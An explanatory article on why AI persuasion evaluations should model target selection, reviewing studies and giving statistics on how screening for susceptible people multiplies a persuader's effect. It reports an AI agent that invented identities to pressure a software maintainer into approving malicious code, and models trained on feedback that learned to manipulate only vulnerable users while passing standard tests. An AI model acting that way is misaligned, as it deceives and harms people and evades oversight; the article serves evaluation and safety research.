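# Why AI persuasion evaluations need to model which people are targeted

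## What is a persuasion evaluation, and what does it mean to choose a target?

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI system changes people's beliefs or behaviour. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*). The result is usually an average. For example, after a model talks to 1,000 people recruited online, their opinions might shift by an average of two points more on a 100-point scale than those of similar people who never talked to it.

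The average effect matters little to a fraudster running an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays money now for a fortune that never arrives. The fraudster needs only the few people who will send money. A model with a small average effect could still do serious harm if used by someone who can find those people, so the average alone is not enough to judge the risk.

In this field, persuasion is any deliberate effort to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or a fear. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief. These nested definitions follow *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), though some writers use "persuasion" only for appeals to reason and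 evidence. Experiments rarely separate the kinds, because a person or an AI system told to change someone's mind will probably mix honest argument with manipulation, as Jones and Bergen (2024) observe in their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. A persuasion evaluation measures whether the person changed, by whatever means.

### The basic experiment

Google DeepMind's test of its Gemini 3 Pro model is a good example of the design. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India through crowd-working platforms, websites where people do short tasks for pay. In the public policy part, each participant first gave an opinion of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. About two thirds, chosen at random, then chatted with the model for at least five exchanges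 while it argued for one side. The rest, the control group, read flip cards that also argued for one side. Everyone then gave an opinion again. Participants could also sign a petition, or donate part of a bonus payment to a campaigning organisation, which they later learned did not exist.

The control group is there because a change between two ratings proves little by itself. People give different answers on different occasions, and ten minutes spent thinking about a subject can shift an opinion without any help from a persuader. The control group reveals how much of this happens anyway. Subtracting its change from the change among the people who talked to the AI leaves the average effect: the mean change caused by the AI across all participants. (Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios instead, for example the odds that a participant switched sides after talking to the model relative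 to the odds after reading the cards. That too is one figure for a whole group.)

The meaning of a measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Flip cards are themselves persuasive text, so comparing a conversation with them measures only what the conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the control group chatted about autumn while others chatted about universal basic income, so the difference between the groups is the whole effect of the persuasive conversation. The average effects from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

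In the statistical definition set out in *Sampling-based randomized designs for causal inference under the potential outcomes framework* (2018), each participant has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without it, and the average effect is the mean of the differences between them. The difference for a single person is that person's susceptibility, meaning how much a given persuasion attempt changes what they believe or do compared with no attempt. Susceptibility depends on the attempt as well as the person, so someone who would never fall for an investment scheme may be very open to a romantic approach.

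No experiment can observe a person's susceptibility directly, because nobody can both have and not have the conversation. An average shift of two points among 1,000 people could mean that everyone moved two points, or that 40 people moved 50 points and the other 960 did not move. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study of adolescents that found similar variation, with heavier social media use associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and no difference for the rest. These associations do not establish that social media use caused the moods, but they are another reason to look beyond the average.

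Some persuasion evaluations involve no people. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published automated methods on fifteen language models, and in seven of the nine, another language model played the person to be persuaded. They used the same stand-in throughout to compare the persuaders fairly, but this also removed most of the variety found in a real population. One method, however, included two simulated characters, one easy to persuade and one hard. The fifteen models' rankings on the two characters correlated at −0.30. With so few models, this correlation could be due to chance, but it doesn't support assuming that the model best at persuading credulous people is also the best at persuading sceptics.

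### Random assignment and random sampling

Calling these experiments "randomised" can mislead, because researchers can use chance at two points. In random assignment, they use it to decide which participants talk to the AI and which join the control group. This makes the comparison fair because the groups are alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured traits. In random sampling, researchers use chance to select the participants from a population. This makes the participants representative, so the average effect among them is a sound estimate of the average effect in that population.

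A study can assign participants randomly without sampling them randomly, or the reverse, and most persuasion studies have only random assignment. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, all recruited through Prolific, Mechanical Turk or Lucid, which are commercial services that supply people for online surveys and tasks. Most experiments, not only those on AI, draw their subjects from nonrandom sources, according to *Optimal Rerandomization via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments* (2019). The results hold for the people who took part, but applying them to anyone else is an extrapolation that may or may not be accurate.

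Larger studies are not more representative if researchers recruit participants in the same way. A chapter on behavioural research, *Quantitative Models of Discounting* (2024), gives the example of a study of cocaine users in which affluent recreational users are unlikely to enrol. Recruiting more volunteers by the same route would still tend to miss them. Similarly, a fraud study that recruits through a survey website would miss people who would send money to a stranger but would never sign up to such a site. Velez and colleagues came closer to the general public by emailing registered voters in three American states, but their participants were still limited to people who accepted the invitation and kept using the researchers' chatbot for a month.

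Even a perfect random sample would only show what happens when an AI system talks to people picked at random, which is not how a fraudster picks people. The sample would also contain few of the people a fraudster is looking for. If one person in 1,000 would send money, a random sample of 1,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of them. Better sampling corrects the estimate of the average effect, but it doesn't measure what a persuader could achieve by choosing targets.

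### Target selection and tailoring

Target selection means choosing whom to try to persuade, while tailoring means adapting the message to a person already chosen. The two are easy to confuse, partly because researchers often call tailoring "targeting" or "microtargeting."

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with tailoring but no selection. The researchers recruited 1,035 people through Prolific, had each pick an everyday question to seek advice on, and collected a questionnaire about their background, values and personality. Some participants then talked to a chatbot that had their profile, and others to one that did not. In several conditions the chatbot also had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. With a profile, it could tell a lonely user that it was the one place to turn to, and mention that it knew the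 user was introverted. But the researchers assigned participants to versions at random, so the chatbot adapted its words to users it had not selected.

The opposite case, selection with no tailoring, is the old email scam about a fortune held up in Nigeria. The sender sends the same implausible story to an enormous list, and the few people who answer have selected themselves. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that the implausibility saves the sender effort by putting off everyone except the most credulous. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes real work. Herley derives this from an economic model rather than from observing scammers, but it still illustrates how a sender can select targets without tailoring the message.

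An evaluation can therefore test thoroughly how well an AI tailors its messages without testing how well it selects targets. If researchers find that a personalised chatbot is about as persuasive as a generic one, they have learned that knowing about a person does not much improve the message. The same knowledge might still help predict whether that person is worth approaching.

### Three ways selection can arise

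A malicious user can choose the targets, as the attacker does in Herley's model. The attacker faces a large population, only some of whom are viable targets, meaning people the attacker would profit from pursuing. The attacker cannot see who is viable, but can combine other observable traits into a screening score, a single number used to rank people. Sorting a larger group this way is called screening. The AI system may take no part in screening and only hold the conversations. A test of its conversational skill would then miss the decision that makes the scheme profitable.

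An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, might also choose whom to approach. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a case from July 2026. An agent was being tested for hacking ability, with internet access on and some safety filters off. It looked up the maintainers of a real open-source software project, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and the attempt failed. The agent seems to have chosen the maintainer because of what that person could approve, not because the person looked easy to persuade. The episode is therefore evidence that agents can select people, but not that they select for susceptibility. An experiment that assigns the system a conversation partner gives it no chance to do either.

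Finally, training can produce selection that no one intended. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users would reward harmful encouragement, such as support for returning to drugs, a model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and encouraged them while behaving properly with the rest. Although the users come to the system, this still counts as selection because the system manipulates some users and not others, rather than only adjusting its wording for each. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what this kind of training can do in principle. Standard tests could miss such behaviour, since the model trained with 2% of such users scored no differently from the original model on tests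 for flattery and toxic language.

### The question, and what decides it

Tests on recruited participants can understate the risk from a persuader who chooses targets, but they can also overstate it. Velez and colleagues argue that the usual experiments probably overstate the political danger of chatbots, because they pay people to sit through a persuasive conversation that few would have had in ordinary life. Akbulut and colleagues leave the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work.

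How much a persuader gains by choosing targets depends on how much susceptibility varies from person to person and how well the persuader can predict it beforehand. Suppose a test finds that the opinions of 1,000 people moved by two points on average. If each person moved two points, choosing among them gains nothing. If 40 people moved 50 points and the rest didn't move, a persuader who could identify those 40 in advance would approach only them and get an average shift of 50 points, 25 times the test's average. A persuader who couldn't predict susceptibility at all would be choosing at random and could expect only the two-point average. Real predictions would fall somewhere in between. For example, if a rough ranking placed 20 of the 40 among its first 100 names, the average shift in that group would be ten points, five times the test's average.

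## Whom do current AI persuasion tests recruit, and what do they find?

The benefit of choosing targets depends on how much people differ, and a test can measure differences only among the people who take part. Most tests with human participants recruit from the same few places. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies, of which five recruited on Prolific, and most of the participants were in the United States. Of the studies' twelve estimates of persuasive effect, ten concern attitudes, one concerns an intention and one concerns behaviour in a quiz.

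On average, the language models in those studies persuaded people about as well as human persuaders did. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and AI systems have improved since then. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues, reported in 2026 that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues is one of the few to measure behaviour as well as belief. It consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. It had 3,749 participants in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India.

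In the finance experiments, the researchers told participants they were trying out an AI investment platform. Participants divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, heard arguments for one of the two, and divided it again. They could then ask to see a financial adviser, and could stake a small real bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health experiments, participants compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one more effective but with a higher risk of side effects. Afterwards they could ask to consult a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

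As in the policy experiments, a control group read flip cards. The rest talked to the model, which had one of two sets of instructions. Under "explicit steering", the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to pursue the goal with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

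Belief change had two yes-or-no measures. Participants who already leaned toward the model's side, or were exactly neutral, counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. Those who started on the opposite side counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. These measures show how many people changed, which an average shift in points does not. But they don't show how far each person moved, since going from 49 to 51 and going from 5 to 95 both count as flips.

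The table gives the odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means the model did no better than the flip cards, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Subject | Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
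| Public policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Public policy | Signing a petition | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Public policy | Committing money | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance | Asking for advice | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
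| Finance | Committing money | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health | Asking for advice | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health | Committing money | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model had its largest effects in finance. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 35% after reading the cards. In health, the model barely outperformed the cards on most measures, and without explicit steering it strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did.

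Part of this contrast comes from the cards. In health, 59% of the people who could strengthen their belief did so after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 49% in finance. The health result looks weak because the health cards achieved 58%, while the finance cards achieved only 17%. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually convincing because they were presented as reviews from a focus group. Participants also rated the model as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The odds ratios therefore don't show that people are easier to persuade about money than about their health.

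Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on belief. In finance, 62% of participants staked some of their bonus after talking to the explicitly steered model, compared with 52% after the cards. In public policy, 40% signed a petition, compared with 34%, and 15% donated, compared with 12%, though the difference in donations could be due to chance. Participants never had more than a few dollars at stake. As the researchers point out, research ethics rules out causing participants real harm, so a test like this can only measure small decisions that might predict whether someone would make a ruinous payment.

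### Differences between countries, and the effect of manipulative tactics

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to commit money in the policy and health experiments, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in seven of the twelve comparisons in the study's appendix (the main text gives nine of fourteen).

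This is good evidence that results from one country may not apply in another, but weaker evidence that susceptibility differs between countries, because the comparison pooled people who talked to the model with people who read the cards. If Indians donate more readily in general, the pooled figures would differ even if the model had the same effect everywhere. The policies discussed also varied by country. Comparing susceptibility would require subtracting each country's control result from its result with the model.

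Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% without it. More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In nine of twelve comparisons across the three subjects, the model's success with and without explicit steering was statistically indistinguishable. In the other three, one in finance and two in health, the model was more successful with explicit steering.

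Conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change beliefs, while those that disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information were more likely to. These are correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear or guilt when a participant was already resisting. Another language model labeled the tactics, and it was reliable only on clear cases, classifying 95% of those correctly but matching human labels on just 57% of a harder set.

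Tactics did not predict success, so developers cannot judge a model's danger from its transcripts alone, and the result depends on having the right people in the test. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their participants and settings leave gaps. They suggest that future work could examine "highly personalised, subliminal techniques to exploit vulnerable populations", and list "mental health, companionship, and romance" as further settings to study. Romance and companionship matter particularly for fraud, since a fraudster may spend weeks building a relationship before asking for money. A single conversation about high-speed rail provides little evidence about who would respond to that approach.

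Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible, according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026). Changing the topic in this way could reveal susceptibility that a discussion of investment funds does not, but it would not by itself change who takes part.

### Tests in which a language model plays the target

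Automated tests can cover situations that would be unethical to test on people, because no one can be harmed. Of these tests, MakeMePay is the closest to fraud. OpenAI reported it in the 2024 system card (a safety document published with a model) for its o1 model. The model under test plays a con artist and talks to another language model that has an imaginary $100. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran a version in which the conversation lasts up to ten rounds and ends early if the target donates or withdraws. Their score is the average donation over 250 conversations.

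OpenAI's companion test, MakeMeSay, measures covert influence. The model receives a secret codeword and tries to get its partner to say it within fifteen rounds. It wins if the partner says the word before the model does and then cannot identify it as the codeword when asked. Other automated tests have a model argue for a false answer to a factual question, encourage a simulated person to eat less meat, or rewrite a text to make it more persuasive.

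If these tests measured one general ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by calculating Spearman's rank correlation between their nine tests' rankings of the fifteen models. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. One test gave unstable results, and the average correlation among the other eight was only 0.25. Across all nine tests, seven different models ranked first. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on two tests and last on another.

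Random noise explains little of the disagreement, since correcting for it raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The smallest models tended to rank as weak persuaders across the tests. But among the five most capable models, which safety rules mainly concern, the average correlation was zero.

Refusals account for some of this. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, as if the model had tried and failed. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every one of MakeMePay, so it ranked near the bottom on both. Leaving refusals out raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

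Models can also decline a task without openly refusing. In the test where models are told to write a misleading paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs. Among the paragraphs that did support the false claim, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's succeeded, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on a manipulation test can therefore mean that a model is good at manipulation but usually declines to do it.

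That unwillingness protects people, but a fraudster can switch to a model that doesn't refuse or find a way around the refusals. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that users may be able to remove the safeguards once a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public. Developers can estimate a model's underlying ability by testing it before its final safety training, but outside researchers usually can't.

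### What population does a simulated person stand for?

In the MakeMePay runs, 250 conversations means 250 attempts to persuade the same target, whereas a study with human participants would normally involve 250 different people. That target is GPT-4.1-mini, the OpenAI model that Dementaviciute and colleagues used wherever a test needed someone to persuade. More conversations give a more precise estimate of how well a model persuades GPT-4.1-mini, but they don't show how other targets would differ. GPT-4.1-mini also gives up nothing of value when it donates, because the money is imaginary.

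Some tests assign different personalities to the simulated people being persuaded. In one, a model tries to talk a reluctant person into a harmless request, and that person is resilient, emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, anxious or overwhelmed by information. Every request is tried on all five personalities, so each contributes a fifth of the average score, regardless of how common such people are. The score is a language model's rating of the attempt and doesn't depend on whether the simulated person agreed.

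Testing on simulated people instead of real ones can also change how the persuading model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues ran their policy conversations with both, varying how much the simulated people knew and how strongly they resisted. Under explicit steering, the model used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses to simulated people, about twice the rate with real participants. Without explicit steering, it used them in 22.3%, more than double the rate with real participants. The researchers think this is probably because simulated people behave differently in conversation.

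There is some evidence that rankings of persuader models can hold up when a different language model stands in for the person being persuaded. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a Claude model in that role on two of the tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. This supports using the tests to compare persuaders, although each check used only twenty items and neither test involved asking for money. Because both stand-ins were language models, the result cannot show how many real people would yield. Across the wider literature, automated scores of argument quality match human judgements well, but automated measures of changes in belief or behaviour have a mixed record.

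A simulated person therefore doesn't represent any particular population unless researchers have matched it to one. Researchers could in principle simulate a rare and highly susceptible person, whom human recruitment would almost always miss, but they would first need to know how such a person behaves.

### How test results affect a model's release

Google has the clearest published link between persuasion tests and release decisions. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and Google still labelled it exploratory in version 3.1 (April 2026). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe additional harm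 can reasonably be expected as a result.

Google also sets a lower alert threshold to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If a test result crosses that threshold, the company investigates further and prepares a response. If a model has reached none of the framework's levels, Google considers its risk acceptable and can release it. A model that has reached the manipulation level needs safeguards, plus a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside users get access.

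Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a manipulation test with 610 participants recruited through Prolific, and the published results are for people based in Britain. Of the participants, 421 talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while 189 read cards. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro was significantly more effective than the cards, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results did not come near the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level and, after similar conclusions about its other risks, approved it for release.

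This was a reasonable test of whether the new model was much more persuasive than the old one to ordinary participants, but it could not have detected a danger confined to a small minority. If one person in 200 were extremely susceptible, the group that talked to the model would contain about two of them, and even if it persuaded both, the overall odds ratio would hardly change. The decision also concerns a model that is now a year old, and Google has since published a safety report for a newer one, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

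Google's threshold refers to high-stakes contexts but doesn't specify whose beliefs or behaviour must change. It's therefore unclear whether a model that severely harmed a few people and left everyone else unaffected would count as changing beliefs "systematically". Google does try to test models with the extra tools and computing power that a real user might add. A list of promising targets would be another such addition, but the Gemini 3 Pro test included nothing equivalent.

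Google's reasoning about security also fits mass persuasion better than selective fraud. The framework recommends against security measures that would greatly slow innovation, partly because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. People can notice and rebut a propaganda campaign, but they may not notice a private conversation with one carefully chosen victim until after the victim has lost money.

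Other companies also address manipulation, in different kinds of documents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive language models are and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Neither of the latter two documents is a rule for deciding when a model is too persuasive to release.

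Developers commit to assessing manipulation under a European Union code of practice, which is voluntary but accompanies a binding law, the AI Act. Article 5 of the Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Because it refers to vulnerabilities, Article 5 comes closer than Google's threshold to identifying who is at risk. Companies' tests do not yet match Article 5 well, because they recruit general samples and measure outcomes less serious than significant harm.

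Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which tasks a company used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. For fraud, regulators would also need to know who the participants were and how many resembled the people a fraudster would choose. Google's Gemini 3 Pro report gives the recruitment platform, the country and the number of participants, but these details are not enough to determine how many participants were similar to a fraudster's likely targets.

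## When does an average over all participants understate the risk?

An average effect understates what a persuader can achieve if the persuader selects people who are more susceptible than the rest. An exact formula gives the size of the gap using only the average effect, the share of people selected, and the covariance between selection and susceptibility.

### The covariance identity

Suppose a persuasion attempt would change person *i* by δᵢ, that person's susceptibility. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if the persuader selects person *i* and 0 otherwise, and let *q* be the share of the population selected. The average of *s*ᵢδᵢ over the whole population equals *q* times the mean effect among the people selected, because everyone else contributes zero.

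The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Here that is *q* × (mean effect among those selected) − *q* × (average effect). Dividing by *q* and rearranging gives:

mean effect among those selected = average effect + Cov(δ, *s*) / *q*

In the earlier example, 40 of 1,000 people move 50 points and the others don't move. A rough ranking places 20 of those 40 among its first 100 names, and those 100 people are selected. If selection is counted as 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, the average product of selection and movement is 20 × 50 / 1,000, or 1 point. The product of the two averages is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 points. The covariance is the difference, 0.8 points, and dividing it by the share of people selected, 0.1, gives 8 points. Adding the overall average of 2 points gives a mean of 10 points among the people selected.

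Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the gap between the two means into three factors:

gap = ρ × √((1 − *q*) / *q*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between selection and effect, and σ is the standard deviation of the effects. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any population and any method of selection. Meng used it to show how far a survey goes wrong when the people who answer differ from those who don't. A persuader who chooses targets can gain from the same gap between the selected group's average and the population's average that makes a survey wrong. *The Price Equation Program* explains that evolutionary biologists use the same covariance to describe how natural selection raises the average of a trait in proportion to the trait's covariance with reproductive success.

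The average over all participants misleads only when people differ in susceptibility and selection is correlated with those differences. If everyone is equally susceptible (σ is zero) or selection is unrelated to susceptibility (ρ is zero), there is no gap between the average effect on the people targeted and the average over all participants.

The middle factor grows as the persuader selects a smaller share of people. It is 3 when the persuader selects 10%, about 10 at 1% and about 32 at 0.1%, so even a weak correlation can matter. Meng estimated a correlation of only −0.005 between responding to a 2016 election survey and supporting Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters responded, that correlation would make the survey underestimate his support by about 2.5 percentage points.

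The formula assumes that the persuader makes the same attempt on everyone. A persuader who tailors the message as well as selecting targets also changes the effects. The formula applies to recruitment too. If susceptible people rarely join online studies, the average effect among participants is already below the population's average before any fraudster selects targets.

### When susceptibility varies smoothly

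Suppose persuasion effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 points and a standard deviation of 4. Most people move a little, a few move a lot, and about 23% move away from the persuader's position. The persuader screens people with a score that correlates 0.3 with the effect, and approaches only the top 1% of scorers.

On a bell curve, the top 1% of scorers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. The score predicts susceptibility only loosely, so we expect them to be 0.3 times as far above the mean in susceptibility. The mean effect among them is about 3 + 0.3 × 4 × 2.67 = 6.2 points, roughly double the average.

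The table gives the mean effect, in points, for other scores and other levels of selectivity, assuming that the score also follows a bell curve and is linearly related to the effect.

| Correlation of score with effect | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 11.1 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 16.5 |

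With a score this weak, selecting more strictly soon adds little, and improving the score helps more. At a correlation of 0.3, narrowing from the top 10% to the top 0.1% discards 99 of every 100 remaining candidates but adds only about two points.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a real score of this kind, taken from a questionnaire designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI system that argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again. Across three experiments, the AI's success rate was 3.9 points higher for each additional standard deviation in questionnaire score.

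In the third of those experiments, the AI talked participants out of a correct, confidently held answer in 42% of conversations. If that rate rises linearly with questionnaire score, the top 1% of scorers would give up their answer about 52% of the time, a lift of only 1.25. This is at best a rough guide to fraud. Most of the participants were psychology students, they had no money at stake, and they filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, whereas a persuader would need the score beforehand. The relationship between score and persuasion was also weak and inconsistent within each experiment.

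Common outcomes leave little room for lift, which is the rate among targeted people divided by the average rate. If 42% of people give way on average, even a perfect targeting score cannot push the rate above 100%, so the lift cannot exceed 2.4. The maximum lift is higher for rarer outcomes.

### When a few people are far more susceptible than everyone else

Suppose one person in 1,000 pays in half of a fraudster's attempts, and everyone else pays in one of 10,000. Nobody pays without being approached, so the payment rate is also the effect of the attempt. A screen flags 1% of the population, including half of the susceptible people. In a population of one million, the expected numbers are as follows:

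| Group | People | Payments if all are approached |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible, flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Susceptible, not flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Others, flagged | 9,500 | 1 |
| Others, not flagged | 989,500 | 99 |

Approaching everyone produces about 600 payments, an average rate of 0.06%. Approaching only the 10,000 flagged people produces about 251, a rate of 2.5%. That is about 42 times the average, even though the screen misses half of the susceptible people and only 5% of those it flags are susceptible.

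Meng's factors show why this lift is so much larger than the twofold lift in the bell-curve example. The middle factor is the same because both persuaders select 1% of people. The correlation between selection and effect is only about twice as large, at 0.16 compared with 0.08 in the bell-curve example. (The 0.08 is lower than the score's own correlation of 0.3 because selection reduces the score to a yes or no.) Most of the difference comes from how much the effects vary relative to their average. The standard deviation is 26 times the average here, compared with 1.3 times in the bell-curve example.

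An ordinary study would probably miss all of this. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including no susceptible person. Because susceptible people pay only half the time, the chance that nobody in the sample pays is higher, at about 55%. Herley calculates the same 37% chance that an attacker who expects one success per 1,000 attempts will find no victim in 1,000 attempts.

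Screening lets a persuader find victims in fewer attempts, but it doesn't make more people vulnerable. The persuader who approaches everyone gets 600 payments, while the one who screens gets 251 from 10,000 attempts. Getting 251 payments without a screen would take about 418,000 attempts. Screening is therefore most dangerous when something limits the number of attempts, such as the labour each one takes or the chance of getting caught.

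### Why the tail matters more than the mean

A fraudster might use either of two AI models. Model A gives every person the same 0.06% chance of paying. Model B produces the pattern just described, with one very susceptible person in 1,000. The two would look equally dangerous on a test that reports only averages. But a fraudster who uses the screen and has time for 10,000 conversations would get about 6 payments with Model A and 251 with Model B.

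Ranking models by the average can even put them in the wrong order. If a new version of Model A doubled everyone's chance of paying to 0.12%, it would appear twice as dangerous as Model B in the test. But the same fraudster would get only 12 payments with it, about a twentieth as many as with Model B.

Reporting the standard deviation along with the mean would help, but the two together don't determine how far the most susceptible people move. If the mean is 3 points, the standard deviation is 4, and effects follow a bell curve, the most susceptible 1% move by 13.7 points on average. But with the same mean and standard deviation, 1% of people could move by 42.8 points while everyone else moves by 2.6. This is the largest average effect possible for 1% of people, because the correlation in Meng's formula is exactly 1.

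A more direct measure is the mean effect among the most affected 1% or 10% of people. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies a version of this measure for policies that help people on average but may harm a minority, and the mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. However, we cannot learn this mean from even a perfect experiment. Suppose outcomes without the treatment follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and outcomes with the treatment follow the same curve shifted upward. Everyone may have moved by the same amount, so that the most affected tenth moved no more than the average. But the experiment would produce the same data if each person's outcome with the treatment were unrelated to their outcome without it, and then the most affected tenth would have moved about 2.5 standard deviations more than the average.

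To estimate how strongly the most affected tenth of participants respond, researchers can use information from before the experiment to predict the treatment's effect on each person, then measure the mean effect among the tenth with the highest predictions. Kallus proves that, apart from sampling error, this figure is never higher than the true mean effect among the most affected tenth, so it gives a minimum. Comparing the highest tenth of the treated group with the highest tenth of the control group doesn't work, because they may be different kinds of people. A fraudster also has to choose targets by observable traits, so the minimum is informative about fraud if the researchers' information resembles the fraudster's. It could be far too low if the fraudster knows something the researchers don't, such as who has paid a scammer before.

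For yes-or-no outcomes, the mean effect among the most affected people depends on only two numbers: the average effect and the share of people whom the treatment moves in the opposite direction. *What's the Harm?*, a 2022 paper, proves this whatever share of the population counts as most affected. In the fraud example nobody moves in the opposite direction, because nobody would have paid without an approach. The average therefore fixes how many people pay, which is 600 in a million for either model. It doesn't determine whether anyone could have identified those 600 in advance. With Model A nobody could, because everyone had the same chance of paying. With Model B, most of them come from a group of 1,000 who differed from other people before the conversation started. For payments, then, the relevant tail is in people's chances of paying, and evaluators can learn about it only by finding out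 what predicts who pays.

### When the average is adequate, or too high

The average is adequate if people respond about equally. For example, if the mean effect is 3 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, targeting the most responsive 1% of people with a score that perfectly predicts response would raise the mean effect to only 4.3 points.

The average is also adequate when susceptibility varies but the persuader cannot predict it. Even plausible predictors can fail. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more accurately at first but were no better at resisting the AI's arguments, so a persuader would have gained nothing by avoiding them.

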